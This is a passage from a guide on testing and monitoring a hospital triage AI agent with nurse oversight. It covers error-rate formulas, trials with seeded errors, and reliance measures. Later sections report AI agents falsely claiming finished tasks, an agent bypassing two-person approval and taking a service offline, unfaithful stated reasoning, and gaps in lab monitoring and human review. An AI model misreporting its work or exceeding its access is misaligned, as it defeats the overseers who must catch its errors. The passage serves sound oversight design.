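| **Agreement:** overruling the agent | The AI Act, FDA, EASA, IMDA and Australia's addendum all expect a person to be able to use their own judgement or step in | Test the override and stop functions before signing |
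| **Agreement:** stated limits | The AI Act, FDA and EASA all expect information about intended use and limitations | Reject a product whose supplier can't name the patients it is for |
| **Agreement:** over-reliance | The AI Act, FDA, EASA and IMDA all recognise that people may trust a system too much | Treat a nurse's signature as weak evidence of a real check |
| **Conflict:** handwritten rules | The AI Act excludes them, FDA can regulate them as devices, and IMDA concentrates on generative AI | Find out who or what chose the points |
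| **Conflict:** benefit of transparency | Disclosure can take a non-urgent product out of FDA's device category, but doesn't change high-risk status in the EU | Ask for the same disclosures everywhere |
| **Conflict:** approval or supervision | IMDA recommends approval for final healthcare decisions, while Australia's example is a person who watches and intervenes | Require approval for every consequential action |
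| **Conflict:** written reasoning | Australia's addendum relies on "auditable reasoning logs", while IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not be faithful | Keep the reasoning, but use the log of function calls as the record of what happened |
| **No pass mark:** catching mistakes | None sets a minimum share of the agent's errors that people must catch | Set one for missed urgent patients and another for false alarms |
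| **No pass mark:** faithful explanations | None sets a minimum share of stated reasons that must be the real ones | Require the input-change and hint tests |
| **No pass mark:** joint performance | None requires the person and the agent together to do better than either alone | Measure all three on the same cases |

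## How to test the person and the agent together, and monitor them in service

The hospital needs a way to measure how well the nurse and the agent perform together before it can hold them to a joint pass mark. The supplier can count the triage agent's errors on 5,000 old records, but a patient's wait depends on what the nurse does with the agent's advice.

Testing the nurse and the agent separately is not enough either, because they may make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, an automated classifier let 116 of 1,053 through, and people blocked only 6 of those 116. People would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

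Mitchell and colleagues add that testing long sequences of actions costs much more than testing single answers. Nobody can test every sequence before launch, so the hospital needs both a trial and monitoring afterwards.

### The pair's error rate

Three numbers determine how often the nurse and the agent together get a patient wrong. The agent errs at a rate *e*. The nurse corrects a share *r* of the agent's errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct recommendations. Two kinds of error remain: errors the nurse did not correct, which make up *e*(1 − *r*) of all cases, and correct advice that the nurse overturned, which makes up (1 − *e*)*w*. This gives:

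pair's error rate = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

For the nurse and the agent together to do better than the agent alone, the nurse has to remove more errors than she adds, so (1 − *e*)*w* has to be less than *er*. If *e* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.4, *w* has to be below 0.04 / 0.9, or about 4.4%. A nurse who catches only 40% of the agent's errors can still improve on its results, but only if she rarely objects when it is right.

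With *r* at 40% and *w* at 3%, the triage nurse corrects 40 of the agent's 100 weekly errors and adds 27, so the total falls to 87. This modest drop no longer looks like a success once the hospital separates the two kinds of error.

| Errors per week | Agent alone | Nurse corrects | Nurse adds | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed | 10 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| False alarms | 90 | 38 | 22 | 74 |
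| All errors | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |

The nurse is good at dismissing false alarms, but she catches only 2 of the 10 urgent patients the agent missed and wrongly downgrades 5 it had flagged. Missed urgent patients rise from 10 to 13, so the department has become more dangerous even though its accuracy has improved. The hospital should apply the formula to urgent patients separately and set a limit for missed patients before anyone looks at the total.

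### A trial with three arms

The trial compares nurses alone, the agent alone, and nurses with the agent, all on the same patients. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that compare a person and an agent together only with the person alone, so they can't show whether the two together do better than the agent alone.

A nurse who judged the same patient twice might remember the first answer. Eight nurses could instead each judge 50 patients alone and 50 others with the agent. The hospital can assign the records so that each of 400 patients gets one judgment from a nurse working alone and one from a different nurse using the agent. Half the nurses should start with the agent and half without it, so that tiredness doesn't affect one condition more than the other. The agent can run on all 400 records in an afternoon.

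The testers also need to know the right answer for each case. The patient's later outcome is the best starting point, but a patient who got quick treatment may have stayed well because of it. Two experienced doctors could settle such cases from the full record, without seeing what the agent recommended.

The nurses should use the real screen, with the usual interruptions and no more time per patient than the rota allows. Some sessions should take place at the end of a night shift. When cases come from old records, the nurse can't examine the patient. Testers can partly make up for this by giving the nurse examination findings on request, or by hiring actors for some of the cases. Without these measures, the trial will probably underestimate the nurses.

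### Planting errors

A nurse who judges 50 patients with the agent will see about five of its errors, but has only about a 40% chance of seeing an urgent patient that it missed. Testers can solve this by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the agent's outputs and checking whether the nurse catches them.

The best errors to plant in a test are the agent's own past mistakes. At the rates in this example, the agent would have missed about 50 urgent patients in 5,000 old visits, and these are the patients a nurse has to catch. Inventing realistic mistakes is harder. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which the designers inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that AI reviewers found them immediately, and making good ones meant deleting text as well as adding mistakes. In triage, a summary that leaves out the patient's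 chest pain would be a much better test than one that lists an impossible pulse of 900.

Someone should check the planted errors before the trial, because a nurse who does not flag a debatable one may disagree that it is an error. For *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw an original experiment beside a version with a planted flaw and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and rated it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. Two senior nurses could check the planted triage errors in the same way.

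Seeded errors should also give no outward sign of failure. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. A trial that relied on crashes and error messages would greatly overestimate how well the nurses catch errors, as would a questionnaire about how carefully they had checked.

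Too many seeded errors can spoil the test, because a nurse who keeps finding mistakes will start looking for them. If the agent is normally wrong about one patient in ten, it should be wrong about as often during the trial. The testers can include more missed urgent patients and fewer false alarms than usual, provided they calculate *r* separately for each kind of error and then apply each result to the real number of errors of that kind.

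The testers have to score the correct recommendations as well as the seeded errors, because the trial uses the correct ones to measure how often nurses reject good advice.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Suppose the agent is wrong about 40 of the 400 patients, with its normal mix of errors. Each nurse gives a quick judgement first, then sees the advice and makes a final decision. The researchers' usual measures would look like this:

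| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (*r*) | Final decision right in 16 of the 40 cases with wrong advice | 40% |
| Over-reliance | Final decision wrong in the other 24 | 60% |
| Under-reliance (*w*) | Final decision wrong in 11 of the 360 cases with right advice | 3% |
| Relative AI reliance | Nurse switched to the right answer in 29 of the 40 cases where she was first wrong and the agent was right | 73% |
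| Relative self-reliance | Nurse kept the right answer in 16 of the 24 cases where she was first right and the agent was wrong | 67% |
| Agreement | Final decision matched the agent's in 373 of 400 cases | 93% |
| Switching | Nurse changed to the agent's answer in 37 of the 64 cases where they first disagreed | 58% |

The last two are the easiest to collect, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, points out that neither shows whether people were right to follow the advice. An override rate has the same weakness.

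The two "relative" measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas, leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The reason, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), is that someone who ends up with the same correct answer as the AI may have recognised good advice or may have reached that answer anyway.

These measures help the hospital find out why errors got through. In 16 of the 24 uncaught errors, the nurse had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. In the other eight, she had the right answer but dropped it after seeing the advice. A different screen might help with those eight, but the nurse would need better training, more time or a second opinion to avoid the other 16.

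If the screen shows the advice immediately, there is no first answer to compare, and the hospital can measure only *r* and *w*. The hospital should still run the trial with the screen the department will use, because asking for a first answer changes how people decide.

### How sure the hospital can be

Catching 16 of 40 errors gives a rate of 40%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%. If *w* really is 3%, the pair would make about 101 errors in 1,000 at the lower end and 72 at the upper end. The trial can't rule out that the nurse makes the results slightly worse.

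The figure for *w* is uncertain too. The nurses overturned 11 of 360 correct recommendations, which gives an interval of about 1.7% to 5.4%. That includes the break-even point of 4.4%. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they treat every decision as independent. Only eight nurses took part, and one careless nurse could account for several of the uncaught errors.

With 160 wrong recommendations and the same 40% caught, the interval would narrow to between 33% and 48%. A hospital that can't run such a large trial could first run the agent in the background, or use it on quiet shifts with a second nurse checking, and collect more cases before relying on it.

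### What to track in service

The hospital most needs to know how many urgent patients waited too long, and it can't learn this from the agent's log. It could list every patient who went to intensive care or needed emergency surgery within 24 hours of arriving, then look up when a nurse first saw them and what the nurse and the agent had each decided. This would also find patients whom both the nurse and the agent overlooked. The hospital can give the diagnoses to the nurses as feedback.

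*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI companies. For a random sample of outputs, a company would note whether and how a person reviewed each one, whether AI helped with the review, what defects were found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. Time to discovery is especially useful in triage, where the harm depends on how soon someone notices a mistake. A hospital that starts checking more outputs will find more errors even if the agent hasn't changed, so it should report errors as a share of the outputs it checked.

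An agent's report that it has finished a task is poor evidence that it has. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks, and several agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed that they had not. If the triage agent reports that it has checked all blood results, the hospital should compare that report with the laboratory system's access log.

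Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did.

### How supervision changes with experience

Nurses in a trial are new to the agent, and their behaviour may change over the following months. The best evidence comes from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of each person's reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

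Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents had improved, it would have been sensible for reviewers to approve more of their work with fewer comments. Reviewers also changed in different directions, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% less.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often, but also interrupt it more. By about 750 sessions, people skip all approvals over 40% of the time, and interruptions rise with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively and step in when necessary. But only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

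In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, whether they shared the coding with the agent or left it all to the agent. Yet sessions in which the agent wrote all the code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared. The projects may have differed, but users who objected equally often did not end up with equally safe code.

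Knowledge of the job seems to help more reliably than familiarity with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, using a language model to rate each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. The model may have rated some users as more expert because they were doing well, but the result still supports the requirement that only nurses who can triage without the agent may supervise it.

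### Seeded errors on live shifts

A hospital can use seeded errors to answer the question that Yu and colleagues had to leave open. It controls how difficult those errors are, so if nurses catch 40% of them in March and 20% of equally difficult ones in September, the nurses have changed.

Other fields already do this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. US medical laboratories have to process samples whose contents the regulator knows but the staff do not. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test was likewise only text on the screen, and approving it did not run anything.

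A triage department has to be more careful, because a nurse might act on a false recommendation about a real patient. These rules would make seeding reasonably safe:

- Every seed is an old case with the patient's identity removed. Nobody ever alters the advice about a patient who is waiting.
- The seed appears only in the quick review on screen, and the software cannot place it in the real queue.
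- The screen reveals the seed as soon as the nurse decides, so that nobody goes looking for a patient who isn't there.
- Seeding stops automatically when the department is busy.
- Staff know that seeds exist, but not when they will appear. Managers see only group results, so that nurses don't treat the seeds as a trap.

Four seeds a week would take about two minutes of nursing time. After a year, a catch rate of 40% on 208 seeds would have an interval of about 34% to 47%. After a month, catching 7 out of 17 seeds would give an interval of roughly 22% to 64%, so the hospital shouldn't react to one bad month.

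Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. This is a serious problem for a single announced exercise, but less so when seeded cases continue indefinitely and look like ordinary ones, because nurses then have to take the same care with every patient. However, a nurse who asks to examine the patient will discover that the case is seeded, so the results cover only the quick look at the screen.

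### Testing approvals at AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want companies developing the most capable AI to test their own staff with seeded errors. These companies increasingly rely on AI agents for research, and on other AI programs to monitor those agents. At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50.

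The first proposed test would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and measure the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The second would plant flawed proposals for decisions the company reserves for people, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, and measure how many the approvers reject. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how long they take to respond to real problems. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

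Apollo has tested some companies' automated monitors with planted failures. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag, so they can't say how well those reviewers perform.

The first test seems practical, provided the company removes every planted flaw before the code goes into use. The second will be harder, because a company makes few decisions of that size and a convincing false proposal takes a lot of work. If approvers rejected four of five planted proposals, the 95% interval for their rejection rate would run from about 38% to 96%, so they could be judging carefully or choosing almost at random. The test could still expose an approver who accepts everything.

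### Twelve kinds of failure

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that someone thought to plant, but records of real incidents can suggest others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two public databases and kept 695 incidents in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people who used or encountered it. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds, and one incident could involve several.

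They rated 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead, while people delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. The last column of the table below gives a hypothetical example of each failure in triage.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Possible form in triage |
|---|---|---|---|
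| Unclear role | 63 | 25 | A nurse takes the agent's note for a doctor's |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 | Nobody can tell whether "no chest pain" came from the patient or the model |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | The screen doesn't show that the agent skipped the laboratory results |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | The nurse can switch the agent off but can't pause it for one patient |
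| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | The agent ranks a child |
| Undetected failure | 114 | 38 | An urgent patient waits, and nobody notices |
| No time to intervene | 6 | 54 | The queue changes before the nurse can object |
| Failed intervention | 25 | 17 | The agent keeps working after the nurse presses stop |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | The old queue returns, but the patient has lost 40 minutes |
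| Drift in behaviour | 43 | 13 | An agent that learns from feedback gradually gives long waits too much weight |
| Authority that spreads | 16 | 28 | A permission for a two-week trial still works a year later |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | Nurses can no longer triage without the agent |

All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both low and high autonomy, though often in different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure was typically a bad document, such as Deloitte's A$440,000 report for the Australian government, which contained fabricated references that an outside academic later spotted. At high autonomy, an agent that builds apps wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones, and more than 170 apps went into use with the flaw.

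An approval step doesn't remove the failures either. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

The study doesn't rule out that lower autonomy is safer. Nobody knows how many agents at each level ran without trouble, and the databases overrepresent dramatic cases that reached the news. Wang and colleagues also derived the 12 kinds from a collection in which two thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, so some of the overlap may come from their method. They draw no conclusions from differences between the counts, although 54 of the 60 cases with no time to intervene involved high autonomy, as one would expect when an agent acts faster than people can react.

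A hospital can best use the list as a set of questions about its own arrangement. The triage agent gives the nurse time to intervene because the queue waits for her decision, but it could easily produce undetected failures and facts of unclear origin. The hospital's incident reports should also include details that the public databases omit: the agent's autonomy level, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone had a chance to stop it, whether staff could undo the result, and who was harmed.

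### When to classify the agent again

Software updates, new permissions, less review and new kinds of patients are all reasons to classify the agent again, because each can make the hospital's earlier decisions and test results out of date.

| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or new code controlling the steps | The agent may decide differently, make different errors or give less faithful reasons | The class, the transparency rating, the run on old visits and the hint test, then the trial if the errors have changed |
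| New permissions or functions | A mistake can reach further, and the agent may read untrusted material | The authority for each action, and the tests of forbidden actions |
| Less review | Nurses may catch fewer errors although the software is the same | The trial, at the new workload |
| New kinds of patients | Nobody knows the error rates for them | The run on old visits and the trial, with those patients |

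Permissions deserve particular attention because suppliers keep adding functions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available functions that agents can call and estimated their use from downloads. Functions that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These figures cover the whole market and don't show that any single product gained permissions, but a hospital should expect its supplier to offer an update that lets the triage agent act as well as advise.

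A reduction in review is easier to overlook, because a change to the rota may cause it without any decision about the agent. Suppose the software stays the same, but the department cuts the nurses' review time from 15 hours a week to 10, and the share of the agent's errors they catch falls from 40% to 25%. If they still overturn 3% of correct advice, they correct 25 errors and add 27. The nurses and the agent together now make 102 errors a week, two more than the agent would make alone.

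The nurses and the agent need a new trial together even after an update that improves the agent. If an update halves the agent's errors from 100 to 50 and the nurses behave as before, they correct 20 errors and add about 29. Together they make about 59 errors, which is fewer than the earlier 87 but more than the 50 the agent would make alone. The hospital would then need to test whether the nurses still prevent enough missed urgent patients to justify the errors they add, and whether they could do so by reviewing fewer, better-chosen cases.
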